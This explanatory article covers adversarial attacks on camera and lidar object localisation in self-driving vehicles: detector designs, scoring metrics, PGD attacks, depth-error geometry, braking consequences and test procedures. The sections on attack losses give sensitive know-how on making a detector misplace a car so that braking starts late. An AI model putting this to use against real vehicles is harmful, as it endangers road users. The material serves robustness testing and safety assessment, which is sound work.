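# Adversarial attacks on 3D object localisation in self-driving vehicles: how to test for them, defend against them and argue that a vehicle is safe

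## How a self-driving vehicle works out where things are

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. This includes object localisation, which means estimating where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian is relative to the vehicle. The system estimates these positions using cameras, usually together with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with what these sensors pick up. For example, a printed pattern on the back of a van, or a laser aimed at the lidar, may make the software miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong place. People who test or approve a self-driving vehicle need to know how much of this interference it can withstand.

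### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car has stopped in the vehicle's lane, 50 m ahead. A camera records the car as a small region of pixels. Each pixel gives the direction the light came from but not how far it travelled, so software has to infer the distance from cues such as the car's apparent size, and a small error in those cues can produce a large error in the distance. A lidar measures the distance directly by timing a pulse of laser light. The pulse returns from the car after about a third of a microsecond, and half of that time multiplied by the speed of light is 50 m. One scan yields many thousands of these measurements, which together form a point cloud, but few of them fall on any one object. A lidar that fires every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically would put roughly 50 points on the back of a car at 50 m, and only a dozen or so at 100 m.

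A neural network called a detector turns this data into 3D bounding boxes, one per object. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) represents each box as eight values: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, one for the heading and one for the class (car, pedestrian and so on). Detectors normally add a confidence score. For the stopped car, the output might be: centre 50 m ahead and 0 m to the side, 4.5 m long, 1.9 m wide, 1.6 m high, facing away, car, 90% confident.

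The detector produces a new set of boxes several times a second. A tracker then links the boxes that seem to belong to the same object into a track, which gives the object's speed. Errors in position therefore cause errors in speed. If two boxes a tenth of a second apart differ by a metre through error alone, the raw difference implies a speed of 10 m/s for a stationary car. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but this makes them slower to respond to real changes in motion. A predictor then extends each track a few seconds into the future, and a planner picks a path and a speed that keep clear of all the predicted paths. The Robot Report describes the software of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in the same order of perception, prediction and planning.

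The planner uses the box's position and size to work out how much room there is. The predictor uses the box's class to determine what sort of movement to expect, and its heading to predict the path, since a parked car angled towards the road looks like a car about to pull out. At 15 m/s and with gentle braking of 3 m/s², the vehicle needs about 38 m to stop, so the planner should start braking soon after the car comes within 50 m. If the box is 5 m too far away, braking starts a third of a second late.

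Not every vehicle separates the stages so clearly. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a network may still estimate where objects are while making a driving decision, but it need not pass boxes from one stage to the next. A tester may then have no position estimates to compare with the true positions, and may have to judge the system by how the vehicle drives.

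### What the vehicles on the road carry

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, combines cameras, lidar and radar. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 m (Waymo, 2024). The fifth generation has 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek, and most of the fleet probably still used it in late summer 2026. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that about 300 of the new Ojai vehicles were in service in August, while *A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026) reports that Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless vehicles in early September. Testing whether Waymo's vehicles resist an attack therefore means testing at least two different sets of sensors.

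Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals that reached the streets of Austin in September 2026, has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Zoox instead mounts identical pods of cameras, lidar and radar on all four corners of its vehicle. Each pod covers 270 degrees, so at least two pods cover every spot around the vehicle, out to 150 m, according to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026). The Next Web's *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch* (2026) puts the total at 40 cameras, radars, lidars and infrared sensors. In China, Baidu's RT6 carries 12 cameras, eight lidars, six radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Electric Vehicle Web's *We check out the Apollo RT6 autonomous taxi*. RoboSense (2026), a lidar maker, announced in March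 that it would supply the lidar for Baidu's next model.

An attacker who fools the cameras on a camera-only vehicle has fooled every sensor it uses to locate objects. Other vehicles combine the camera's estimate with a second measurement. Waymo (2026) says that its short-range lidars let the system attach accurate distances to camera images, which matters most close to pedestrians and opening car doors. Whether the second measurement corrects the camera's estimate under attack depends on how the software combines them, so this needs a separate test.

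### How detectors turn data into boxes

Camera detectors differ mainly in how they work out a position on the ground from a flat image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into three groups.

Monocular detectors predict 3D boxes directly from a single image. FCOS3D, for instance, adapts a 2D detector to output depth, size and heading as well. A successor, PGD-Det, also models how uncertain each depth estimate is and uses the relations between objects to improve the estimates.

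The second family consists of bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors with explicit depth. A BEV detector maps image features onto a ground plan before it places any boxes, which lets it merge the views of several cameras. BEVDet does this using monocular depth estimation, which predicts distance from a single camera image. For each small patch of the image, the network assigns a probability to each of a range of distances. It spreads the patch's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities, then adds up the features that fall in the same cell of the plan. If the most probable distance for our stopped car shifts from 50 m to 55 m, the car's features land in the wrong cells and the box tends to shift too. BEVDepth works the same way but improves the training by comparing the network's predicted depths with measured ones, taken from lidar points projected onto the images. Another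 variant, BEVDet4D, adds earlier frames.

BEV detectors without explicit depth work in the opposite direction. DETR3D starts from candidate positions in 3D space. It projects each one into the camera images, uses the image features at that spot to adjust the candidate, and repeats this over several rounds. PETR attaches information about 3D position to the image features themselves. BEVFormer starts from the cells of the ground plan and collects features for each cell from current and earlier images. All three still infer distance from pixels, but they do so inside the network without producing a depth map, so a tester can't easily read off the distance.

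Lidar detectors start from measured distances, but a point cloud is an irregular list of points with mostly empty space between them, and neural networks work best on regular grids. VoxelNet divides space into small cubes called voxels, summarises the points inside each cube as a list of numbers, and runs a network over the resulting 3D grid. PointPillars does not divide space by height, so it groups the points into vertical columns called pillars. This makes the grid flat, so the detector can process it like an image, which is faster. Both detectors work from summaries of cells, and for a distant object, a cell's summary may be based on only one or two points.

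All these detectors locate other road users. Finding the vehicle's own position on a map is a separate task, also called localisation, and it can also be attacked. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered roadside objects with material that absorbs near-infrared light. This degraded the matching of lidar scans that a vehicle uses to find its position.

### How a score counts a box as found

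To score a detector, a tester runs it on recorded drives in which people have marked the true boxes, then decides which predictions match which real objects, usually by one of two rules.

One rule measures overlap using intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the volume that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. KITTI, an older and still popular dataset, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The other rule, used by the nuScenes dataset, counts a match when the centres of the two boxes, seen from above, lie within a threshold distance of each other. The dataset repeats the count for thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

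Either rule marks each detection as correct or false. The evaluator then goes through the detections from most to least confident. At each step, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes, and nuScenes also averages over its four distance thresholds.

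If a predicted box has the right size and heading but is shifted by d metres along its length L, its IoU with the true box is (L − d) / (L + d). For a sideways shift, the width replaces L. The table uses this formula to show how far a box can be shifted and still count as correct, for a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide and for a 12 m bus.

| Error in the box | IoU | Match at IoU 0.7 | Match at IoU 0.5 | nuScenes thresholds met |
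|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 0.7 m too far away | 0.73 | yes | yes | 3 of 4 |
| Car, 1.2 m too far away | 0.58 | no | yes | 2 of 4 |
| Car, 1.2 m to the side | 0.23 | no | no | 2 of 4 |
| Bus, 1.9 m too far away | 0.73 | yes | yes | 2 of 4 |

The bus's estimated position is nearly two metres off, yet it passes the strict overlap test. The distance rule has a different weakness. It treats a car placed 1.2 m too far away the same as one placed 1.2 m to the side, though the sideways error could put the car in the wrong lane.

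For this reason nuScenes also reports the translation error, the distance in metres between the predicted and true centres on the ground, averaged over matched objects. It then folds everything into one number, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))]

The sum runs over five average errors e: translation in metres, size, heading in radians, velocity in m/s, and attributes such as whether a car is parked or moving. Half of the score comes from mAP and a tenth from each error.

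A detector could place every box 1.5 m too far away and still get a respectable NDS, if it found every object, invented none, and got every size, heading, speed and attribute right. It would fail at the two tight thresholds and pass at the two loose ones, so its mAP would be 0.5. Its translation term would be zero and the other four terms would be perfect, giving an NDS of (2.5 + 4) / 10 = 0.65. For comparison, the larger version of PETR that Xie and colleagues tested scored 0.455 on unaltered images. Real detectors lose most of their points by missing objects and inventing others, so the higher score doesn't make this hypothetical detector a good one.

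nuScenes computes the translation error only over boxes within 2 m of a real object. If an attack moves a car by 5 m, nuScenes leaves the car out of that average and counts one missed object and one false one, so the reported translation error can improve.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial input is an input, or a physical scene, that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In the usual formal definition, given by Yan and Yin (2025) in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, the attacker adds a perturbation to the original input and must keep its size within a budget ε. For images, the budget often limits how much any single pixel value can change, so that a person would hardly notice the difference. An adversarial patch is an optimised pattern that covers only one region of an image or surface, with no limit on how much it changes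 the appearance of that region.

The standard way to search for a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Xie and colleagues use, with I for the image and r for the perturbation, one step is:

rₖ₊₁ = Proj[ rₖ + α · sign(∇L(I + rₖ)) ]

L is a loss, a number that grows as the detector's output gets worse. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each value moves one small step α in it. Proj then pulls back any value that has changed by more than the budget ε. The attacker repeats this many times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single large step instead. The choice of L determines what the attack aims to disrupt. To attack localisation, Xie and colleagues add up the absolute errors in position, heading and velocity over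 all objects and use PGD to make the total as large as it can.

Changes this small can matter because an image contains so many values. A 1,600 by 900 colour image has 4.3 million. If the loss responded linearly and equally to all of them, random changes would mostly cancel, and their net effect would grow with the square root of that number, about 2,000. PGD pushes every value in the harmful direction, so its effect would grow with the number itself and be about 2,000 times larger for the same change per pixel. Real networks aren't linear, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it explains how a detector can pass a test with random noise and fail one with PGD.

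PGD also works on point clouds. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues use it to shift each lidar point by a limited distance. They also delete the points that influence the detector most, or add a few new ones where they do the most harm.

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. An attack that uses this access is a white-box attack, and one made without it is a black-box attack. Yan and Yin divide black-box attacks by what the attacker can observe. Some attackers can query the model and see its confidence scores, some see only its final decisions, and some build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. Transfer is the most likely route for an outsider, who can rarely query the detector in someone else's vehicle. A developer has white-box access to its own model and has good reason to use it, because white-box attacks are a harsher test. Even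 then, PGD finds only the weaknesses that its search reaches, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model has none.

A digital attack changes the data after the sensor has recorded it, while a physical attack changes the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor. The PGD attacks in the examples above are all digital. To carry out such an attack on a moving vehicle, someone would have to alter the camera images in real time, which Xie and colleagues concede is hard. A physical patch has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. A digital attack can put lidar points anywhere, but a real lidar reports points only along the directions in which it fires. Yan and Yin list several dozen classic attack methods and mark only two as physical. One of them, expectation over transformation, optimises the pattern over many simulated views rather than one image. Digital attacks are easy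 to run and repeat, and they show where a model is weak, but they are much weaker evidence of what a person standing at the roadside could achieve.

Attacks on object localisation have three possible goals: hiding (a real object vanishes from the output), creation (a false object appears) and displacement (a real object stays in the output but moves). Lao and colleagues sort earlier attacks on lidar perception into signal injection, object removal and mis-categorisation. The first two correspond to creation and hiding. The third gives an object the wrong class, which can mislead the predictor even when the box is in the right place. Their list omits displacement, in which the detector still reports an object with the correct label but places it a few metres from its true position. Counting the objects found does not reveal small displacements, so a test for them has to follow each object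 individually and record its position error in metres.

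## How a small image error becomes a large position error

An attack can shift a car's estimated position by several metres while barely changing the image, because the error grows on its way through the system. Altered pixel values change the features that the detector's network computes. The changed features then alter the detector's estimates, such as where the car's edges are or how deep its pixels are. The detector uses geometry to convert these estimates into a position on the road, and an error of one pixel becomes a larger error in metres the further away the car is.

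"Pixel error" can mean a change in brightness, such as a pixel going from 120 to 124 on a scale of 0 to 255, or a shift in position, such as the detector placing the bottom edge of a car one pixel too low. No general formula converts one into the other. How far an edge moves for a given change in brightness depends on the network, so a tester has to attack the network to find out. The tester can then convert the shift into metres by hand, using only the camera's focal length and one or two measurable lengths.

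### What one pixel costs

Let Z be the depth of a car, meaning its distance along the direction in which the camera points. If the car is H metres tall and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the car appears h pixels tall, and similar triangles give h/f = H/Z. So

Z = fH / h

Differentiating gives dZ/dh = −fH/h², and replacing h with fH/Z turns this into an error in depth of about

Z² / (fH) for each pixel of error in h.

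In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall appears 94 pixels tall at 20 m, and a one-pixel error in that height shifts its estimated distance by 0.2 m. At 50 m the car appears 37.5 pixels tall and the same error shifts the estimate by 1.3 m. At 80 m it appears 23 pixels tall and the shift is 3.4 m. The error grows with the square of the distance, so it is sixteen times larger at 80 m than at 20 m. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out bounds of this kind for an early camera-based cruise control.

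Sideways position is much less sensitive to pixel errors than depth is. An object x pixels from the centre of the image lies X = xZ/f metres to the side, so a one-pixel error shifts its estimated position sideways by Z/f, or 0.04 m at 50 m. The depth error from one pixel is Z/H times as large, or about 33 times at 50 m. A depth error also shifts the box sideways a little, because the box moves along the line of sight. If the detector places a car at 55 m when it is 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side, it also places the car 3.85 m to the side.

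A detector can estimate depth from the point where the car touches the road, as well as from the car's apparent height. If the camera sits Y metres above a flat road and the contact point appears y pixels below the horizon, then Z = fY/y. A stereo system has two cameras a distance b apart and measures the disparity D, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two images, which gives Z = fb/D. Because all three formulas have the same form, the depth error per pixel is Z²/(fL) in each case, where L is the car's real height, the camera height Y or the camera separation b.

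| What the system measures | Formula | Error per pixel at 20 m | At 50 m | At 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a car 1.5 m tall | Z = fH/h | 0.2 m | 1.3 m | 3.4 m |
| Road contact, camera 1.5 m up | Z = fY/y | 0.2 m | 1.3 m | 3.4 m |
| Disparity, cameras 0.54 m apart | Z = fb/D | 0.6 m | 3.7 m | 9.5 m |
| Sideways position | X = xZ/f | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0.06 m |

Stereo looks worst because the two cameras are closer together than a car is tall, though stereo software can estimate disparity to a fraction of a pixel. KITTI's cameras have a shorter focal length, 721 pixels. For these cameras, *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a one-pixel disparity error causes a depth error of 0.1 m at 5 m and 5.8 m at 50 m. The formula gives 6.4 m at 50 m because it is an approximation for small changes in disparity, and one pixel is a large change when the disparity is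 only about eight pixels.

The height formula is also sensitive to errors in H, the car's real height. A single camera can't measure H, so the network has to estimate it from the car's appearance, and an estimate that is 5% too high puts the car 5% too far away. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, found that a height error of 0.1 m could shift the depth by as much as 4 m, which matches the formula's result for a car 1.5 m tall at 60 m. An attacker could exploit this without moving any edge. If the network mistook our car for a van 1.9 m tall, the same 37.5 pixels would put it at 63 m instead of 50 m.

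### Where the formulas stop applying

Even with perfect inputs, Z = fH/h doesn't give the distance to the centre of a car. The nearest part of the car looks tallest and sets the height of the box in the image, so the formula gives the depth of the nearest end. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, showed that the bare formula therefore places objects too close, and large vehicles most of all. They derived a correction. If θ is the angle between the car's length L and the camera's axis, and W is the car's width, the centre lies further back by

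Δ = (L/2)|cos θ| + (W/2)|sin θ|

For a car 4.5 m long seen directly from behind, Δ is 2.25 m. The correction removes the bias but makes the depth depend on the estimated heading. If an attack changed that estimate by 90 degrees, Δ would fall to 0.95 m and the box would move 1.3 m closer, even though the car's height in the image hadn't changed.

*MonoDGP* (2024) describes a detector that learns from data the difference in depth between an object's front and its centre. The detector assumes that the camera's roll and pitch are zero, but real vehicles pitch whenever they brake. This matters most for a detector that estimates distance from where an object meets the road. A tilt of 0.05 degrees moves the horizon by about one pixel, which adds 1.3 m to the distance error at 50 m.

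A bigger limitation is that a neural network doesn't have to use any of these formulas, because it learns whatever cues worked on its training images. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which cues an early depth network called MonoDepth had learned. They pasted cars into KITTI street scenes and varied their size and vertical position separately. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the estimated distance grew roughly as it should. When they shrank the car but kept its contact point with the road fixed, the estimate didn't change. The network also needed a strong edge where the object met the road, and it often failed to detect objects absent from its training images, such as a fridge. A false edge on the road would presumably have changed this network's distance estimate more than a pattern that altered the car's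 apparent size.

Newer detectors still seem to rely on an object's vertical position in the image. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Lu and colleagues' detector, GUP Net, in a driving simulator with the camera at the usual height for a car, and then moved the camera. With the camera 0.76 m higher, the detector placed objects 0.63 m too close on average. With the camera 0.70 m lower, it placed them 0.53 m too far away. Raising the camera makes a car appear lower in the image, and the network had learned to associate lower positions with closer objects. Depth calculated from the road plane errs in the opposite direction, so averaging the two estimates cancelled part of the error. An attacker who knows which cue a detector relies on most knows what to alter. Defenders may benefit from combining two cues whose errors go in opposite directions.

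An attack can also move the estimated depth much further than any plausible shift of an edge would, because the network combines cues in its own way. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) chose cars and people less than 50 m away in KITTI images and searched for small brightness changes that would push each object's estimated depth towards 100 m without affecting the rest of the scene. The estimates came out three to four times too large, in one case 80 m for an object at 20 m. Under the height formula, a car would have to shrink from 94 pixels to 23 to produce that error, but nothing had visibly shrunk in the attacked images. This was a digital attack on depth maps, and a detector that uses such a map to place boxes might correct part of the error. Still, the result shows that the figures in the table, which give the position error caused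 by a given pixel shift, are not upper limits. A tester has to measure separately how far an attack can move the learned depth.

### How much of ordinary error is position error

Even without an attack, most of a detector's mistakes are in position. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection*. They trained a single-camera detector on KITTI and scored it on cars, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 0.7. They then replaced one kind of output at a time with its true value and scored the detector again. They also did the reverse, starting from the true boxes and replacing one value at a time with the detector's prediction. The scores are average precision in per cent.

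| Value swapped | Predicted boxes, this value corrected | True boxes, this value predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.12 | 99.97 |
| Depth | 38.01 | 25.25 |
| Centre of the car in the image | 23.90 | 46.33 |
| Depth and centre together | 78.84 | 12.13 |
| Size | 11.96 | 80.50 |
| Heading | 11.88 | 70.89 |

(The paper's text gives 18.97 instead of 23.90 for the corrected centre.) Correcting the position multiplied the score by seven, while correcting the size or the heading did almost nothing. In the reverse test, otherwise perfect boxes scored 12% when given the detector's positions, hardly better than the detector itself. Size and heading do matter, since using the predicted size lowers the score of true boxes by about 20 points, but the position errors were so large that they hid this.

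Part of the effect comes from how strictly boxes are scored. The average car in KITTI is 3.53 m long, so a box can be at most 0.62 m off along that length and still pass. Ma and colleagues calculated that at 60 m, misplacing the car's centre in the image by four to eight pixels would make the box fail. That figure is for shifts across the image, where each pixel moves the estimated position by about 0.08 m. By the height formula, a one-pixel error in the car's height in the image would change the estimated distance by more than 3 m at that range. Ma and colleagues concluded that detectors of the time could hardly ever place distant cars accurately, and they got better results by leaving cars beyond 60 m out of the training data.

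Later work supports this, though the size of the effect varies. In simulator experiments by Kumar and colleagues, with the camera at its usual height, using the true depth raised the score from 54% to 70% and using the complete true position raised it to 82%, while using the true size added only two points. When they required an overlap of just 0.5, the score started at 76% and the true depth added six points, so the looser threshold hides much of the position error. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) explains that such experiments are limited because they correct only boxes that lie within 4 m of a real object and don't add missing ones. A car displaced by 5 m therefore stays wrong.

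*Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (2022) used the nuScenes distance rule instead of overlap and found that most of the position error lay along the line of sight, as expected from the geometry. The problem remains. On a large collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, *RefineAny3D* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised a strong detector's score by 30 points by giving it the true depths, but giving it depths from a leading general-purpose depth model lowered the score by nearly four points. An attack on depth therefore targets the quantity that camera detectors already estimate worst.

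### Braking ten metres late

Position matters for safety because the planner uses the distance to an obstacle to decide when to brake. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h towards a stopped car needs 16 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If it starts braking only 6 m from the car, 10 m too late, it hits the car at about 39 km/h.

Braking at a m/s² from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a). If the vehicle starts d metres late, it reaches the obstacle with exactly the speed that those missing d metres would have removed:

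impact speed = √(2ad)

The starting speed cancels out, so a vehicle doing 100 km/h, which needs 64 m to stop, also hits at 39 km/h if it starts braking 10 m late. Impact speed rises with the square root of the distance by which braking is late, so the first metre adds the most speed. Braking 1 m late means an impact at 12 km/h, 2 m late means 18 km/h and 5 m late means 28 km/h.

The error is much harder to cause at a low starting speed. At 50 km/h, the detector must still report 16 m when the car is 6 m away. By the height formula, the car's box would have to be 117 pixels high instead of 308. At 100 km/h, the detector must report 64 m when the car is 54 m away, which takes a box of 29 pixels instead of 35. Errors of a few pixels are therefore mainly a danger at high speed. In town, an attacker would have to make the depth about 2.6 times too large, and a small shift of an edge cannot do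 that. The digital attack on depth maps caused an even larger error, but physical tests are needed to show how much of that effect an attacker could reproduce with a real object on the street.

The example also assumes that the vehicle has no spare braking capacity. Most planners would brake earlier and more gently, and could brake harder once the estimate improved, so whether a real vehicle corrects itself in time must be tested separately. Underestimating the distance is dangerous too, because a car that seems 10 m too close can make the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily with traffic behind it.

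### Wrong label, missed object, displaced object

A wrong label does the least direct harm, because the box is still there and the planner avoids it. The predictor may still make errors, for example by predicting that a pedestrian labelled as a traffic cone will stay still. If the detector estimates height from vehicle type, a wrong label can also cause a position error, as with the car mistaken for a van.

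When the detector misses an object, the planner can't account for it. But developers can write checks for signs of a miss, such as a track that suddenly ends in the middle of the road or a cluster of lidar points with no box around it.

A displaced car is the hardest of the three to notice because the camera's output still shows the right label and a continuous track. The confidence score may not reveal the error either. The 2022 analysis on nuScenes found that clearly visible objects often kept a high score even when their estimated distance was far off. You et al. found a similar problem in stereo systems with no attacker involved. The systems detected cars reliably but shifted the whole car, in one example by about 2 m, which put it completely outside its true box.

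An obvious check is to draw the box back onto the image. A box that is too far away looks too small for the car, and *RefineAny3D* uses a vision-language model to spot this mismatch and correct the depth. The check fails if the box is also too big. A car 1.65 m tall at 55 m covers the same 37.5 pixels as a car 1.5 m tall at 50 m, and both heights are ordinary for a car. A sideways error is much easier to see, since moving a box 1 m to the side at 50 m shifts it by 25 pixels.

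A car's apparent motion can reveal that the detector has misplaced it, depending on the type of error. If a vehicle is driving at 100 km/h towards a stopped car and the detector always places that car 18% too far away, the car seems to reverse towards the vehicle at 18 km/h, which ought to look odd. If the error is a constant 10 m, the car appears to stand still, so its motion doesn't reveal the error.

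There is good evidence that missing a car is still worse than misplacing it, since a planner can at least react to a car in the wrong place. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) compared several kinds of perception error, and missed objects did the most harm. When the car ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Those collisions happened after the car was detected again, because the controller treated it as a new object. Xie and colleagues likewise found that attacks on the label, which can make a detector lose an object, generally lowered detection scores more than attacks on position did.

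The objection is right when both errors last equally long, because a missed car is in effect placed infinitely far away and so delays braking at least as much as a car placed 10 m too far away. But the harm from a short miss can be similar to the harm from a displacement. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that misses the car for 0.6 seconds travels 8.3 m further before braking. In the just-sufficient braking example, it then hits the car at 36 km/h, compared with 39 km/h for the 10 m displacement. A displacement may also last longer than a miss, because nothing in the output triggers a recheck.

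Collision data don't show clearly how many collisions come from displaced objects rather than missed ones. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorted the collisions of several end-to-end planners by whether the planner had detected the object that it hit. The planner had missed the object in 11% to 21% of collisions and detected it in 71% to 85%, so plain misses explain only a minority. But "detected" meant within 2 m of the true position, so a car displaced by 5 m would normally count as missed, and a planner can also hit a car that it has located perfectly. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out the same ambiguity, so some of the harm that studies blame on misses may come from displacement.

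Once a tester has recorded the position error in metres, they can work out how it would affect the vehicle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises mAP and NDS for treating all errors alike, and proposes weighting each error by the effort the vehicle would need to avoid a collision. The braking formula gives a cruder measure. If a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² has just enough room to stop, it can start braking at most 0.64 m late to keep the impact below 10 km/h. The loosest nuScenes threshold accepts a detection that places a car 4 m too far away, and braking 4 m late in the same situation would mean an impact at 25 km/h.

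## Testing camera detectors with altered images

The cheapest way to measure how far an attack can move a detector's boxes is to alter recorded images and rerun the detector on them. But the results of such digital tests depend heavily on the setup. Two studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors, largely because they set up their attacks differently.

### Running the test

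1. Choose the detector and the data. Test the version that will go into the vehicle, at its real image resolution and with the earlier frames it normally uses, and add one or two published detectors for comparison. If the attack uses a reusable patch, optimise it on one set of scenes and score it on another.
2. Set the limit: how far any pixel value may change on the 0 to 255 scale or, for a patch, how much of the object it may cover.
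3. Choose a loss for each attack goal: hiding, creation and displacement.
4. Run the attack at increasing strengths, with more steps and higher limits, until the results stop getting worse. Run random noise or a random patch of the same size as a control.
5. Record each object's position error in metres, as well as mAP.

The nuScenes translation error leaves out boxes more than 2 m from a real object, so it misses larger position errors. A box with the wrong depth still covers roughly the same part of the image, so a tester can pair boxes by their overlap in the image, then measure the distance between them on the ground. The pairing can be wrong when one car partly hides another, so someone should check those cases by eye.

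The tester should record whether the detector places the car too far away or too close. The median error is worth reporting, but the 95th percentile error and the share of objects displaced by more than the vehicle can tolerate are more relevant to safety. It helps to report all three separately for near and distant objects.

### Choosing the loss

For their classification attacks, Xie and colleagues used cross-entropy, which for objects with one correct class comes down to

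L_cls = −(1/N) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where N is the number of real objects and qᵢ is the detector's confidence in the correct class of object i. Raising this loss makes the detector mislabel objects or lose them altogether. Position doesn't appear in it. Their localisation loss is

L_loc = (1/N) Σᵢ ( |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| + |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ| + |vᵢ − v̂ᵢ| )

where p, θ and v are the predicted position, heading and velocity, and the hats mark the true values. The bars mean the absolute differences, added up over all components. If the detector places a stopped car 5 m too far away, turns it by 0.1 radians and gives it a speed of 1 m/s, the car contributes 5 + 0.1 + 1 = 6.1 to the sum.

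The localisation loss gives equal weight to errors of one metre, one radian and one metre per second, so an attack can raise the loss without changing the car's predicted position. The results suggest this happened. In single-step attacks on five detectors, the localisation loss caused larger velocity errors than the classification loss in all five, but larger translation errors in only three.

The localisation loss also covers only boxes that still match a real object, so the attack stops pushing a box once it is beyond the matching distance, and ends when no boxes match. The results therefore show how easily an attack can move a box beyond that distance, but not how much further it could move it.

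To find the largest displacement, a tester can use a simpler loss, the predicted distance of a chosen car minus its true distance. Maximising this loss makes the car appear farther away, and minimising it makes the car appear closer. The search also needs a penalty for when the detector's confidence drops too low, or it may make the detector miss the car altogether. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) uses a signed target of this kind against networks that estimate depth. At the strongest setting, the target car's estimated depth shifted by about 10% in the chosen direction, which would be 5 m for a car at 50 m.

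They also measured how five published attacks on detection affected depth estimates. The attacks cut mAP from 75% to 47% on average, but the average relative depth error hardly changed, from 0.1878 to 0.1883. The detectors were older 2D models, separate from the depth networks, so the two outputs may be more closely linked in a BEV detector. Still, a tester who has only attacked detection can't assume the result also applies to distance estimates.

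### What the attacks did to common detectors

Xie and colleagues attacked 17 versions of seven detector families and variants on nuScenes-mini, a ten-scene sample. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for between 1 and 50 steps, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 per step and up to 5 in total. In separate tests, they pasted a patch onto the centre of every object and scaled it with the object's size in the image, much as a real sticker would look smaller on a distant car.

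Every detector did badly, and attacks on classification lowered mAP more than attacks on localisation. Averaged over all versions and strengths, mAP was 0.067 under pixel attacks on classification and 0.103 under pixel attacks on localisation. With patches, it was 0.061 for classification and 0.130 for localisation. But the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) was about the same for both kinds of pixel attack, at 0.145 and 0.141, because it includes separate error terms.

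The detectors differed more under localisation attacks than under classification attacks. BEVDepth and PGD-Det, a monocular detector, had similar nuScenes detection scores (NDS) on unaltered images, at 0.417 and 0.409. Under pixel attacks on localisation, BEVDepth's NDS was 0.169, 53% higher than PGD-Det's 0.111. Under classification attacks, PGD-Det scored higher, at 0.170 against BEVDepth's 0.144.

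Good depth estimates seemed to help. BEVDepth, which learns depth from lidar measurements, scored about 40% higher under attack than BEVDet, which doesn't. But DETR3D, which produces no depth map, was the single-frame detector that best withstood localisation attacks.

Earlier frames helped as long as the attacker hadn't altered them. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, adding a clean earlier frame raised BEVDepth's average score from 0.149 to 0.214 and BEVDet's from 0.107 to 0.159. A real attacker would probably affect many frames in a row, so the researchers also attacked every frame fed to BEVFormer, which carries features forward from one frame to the next. The error in those features rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When ten clean frames came before a single attacked one, the error was 0.16.

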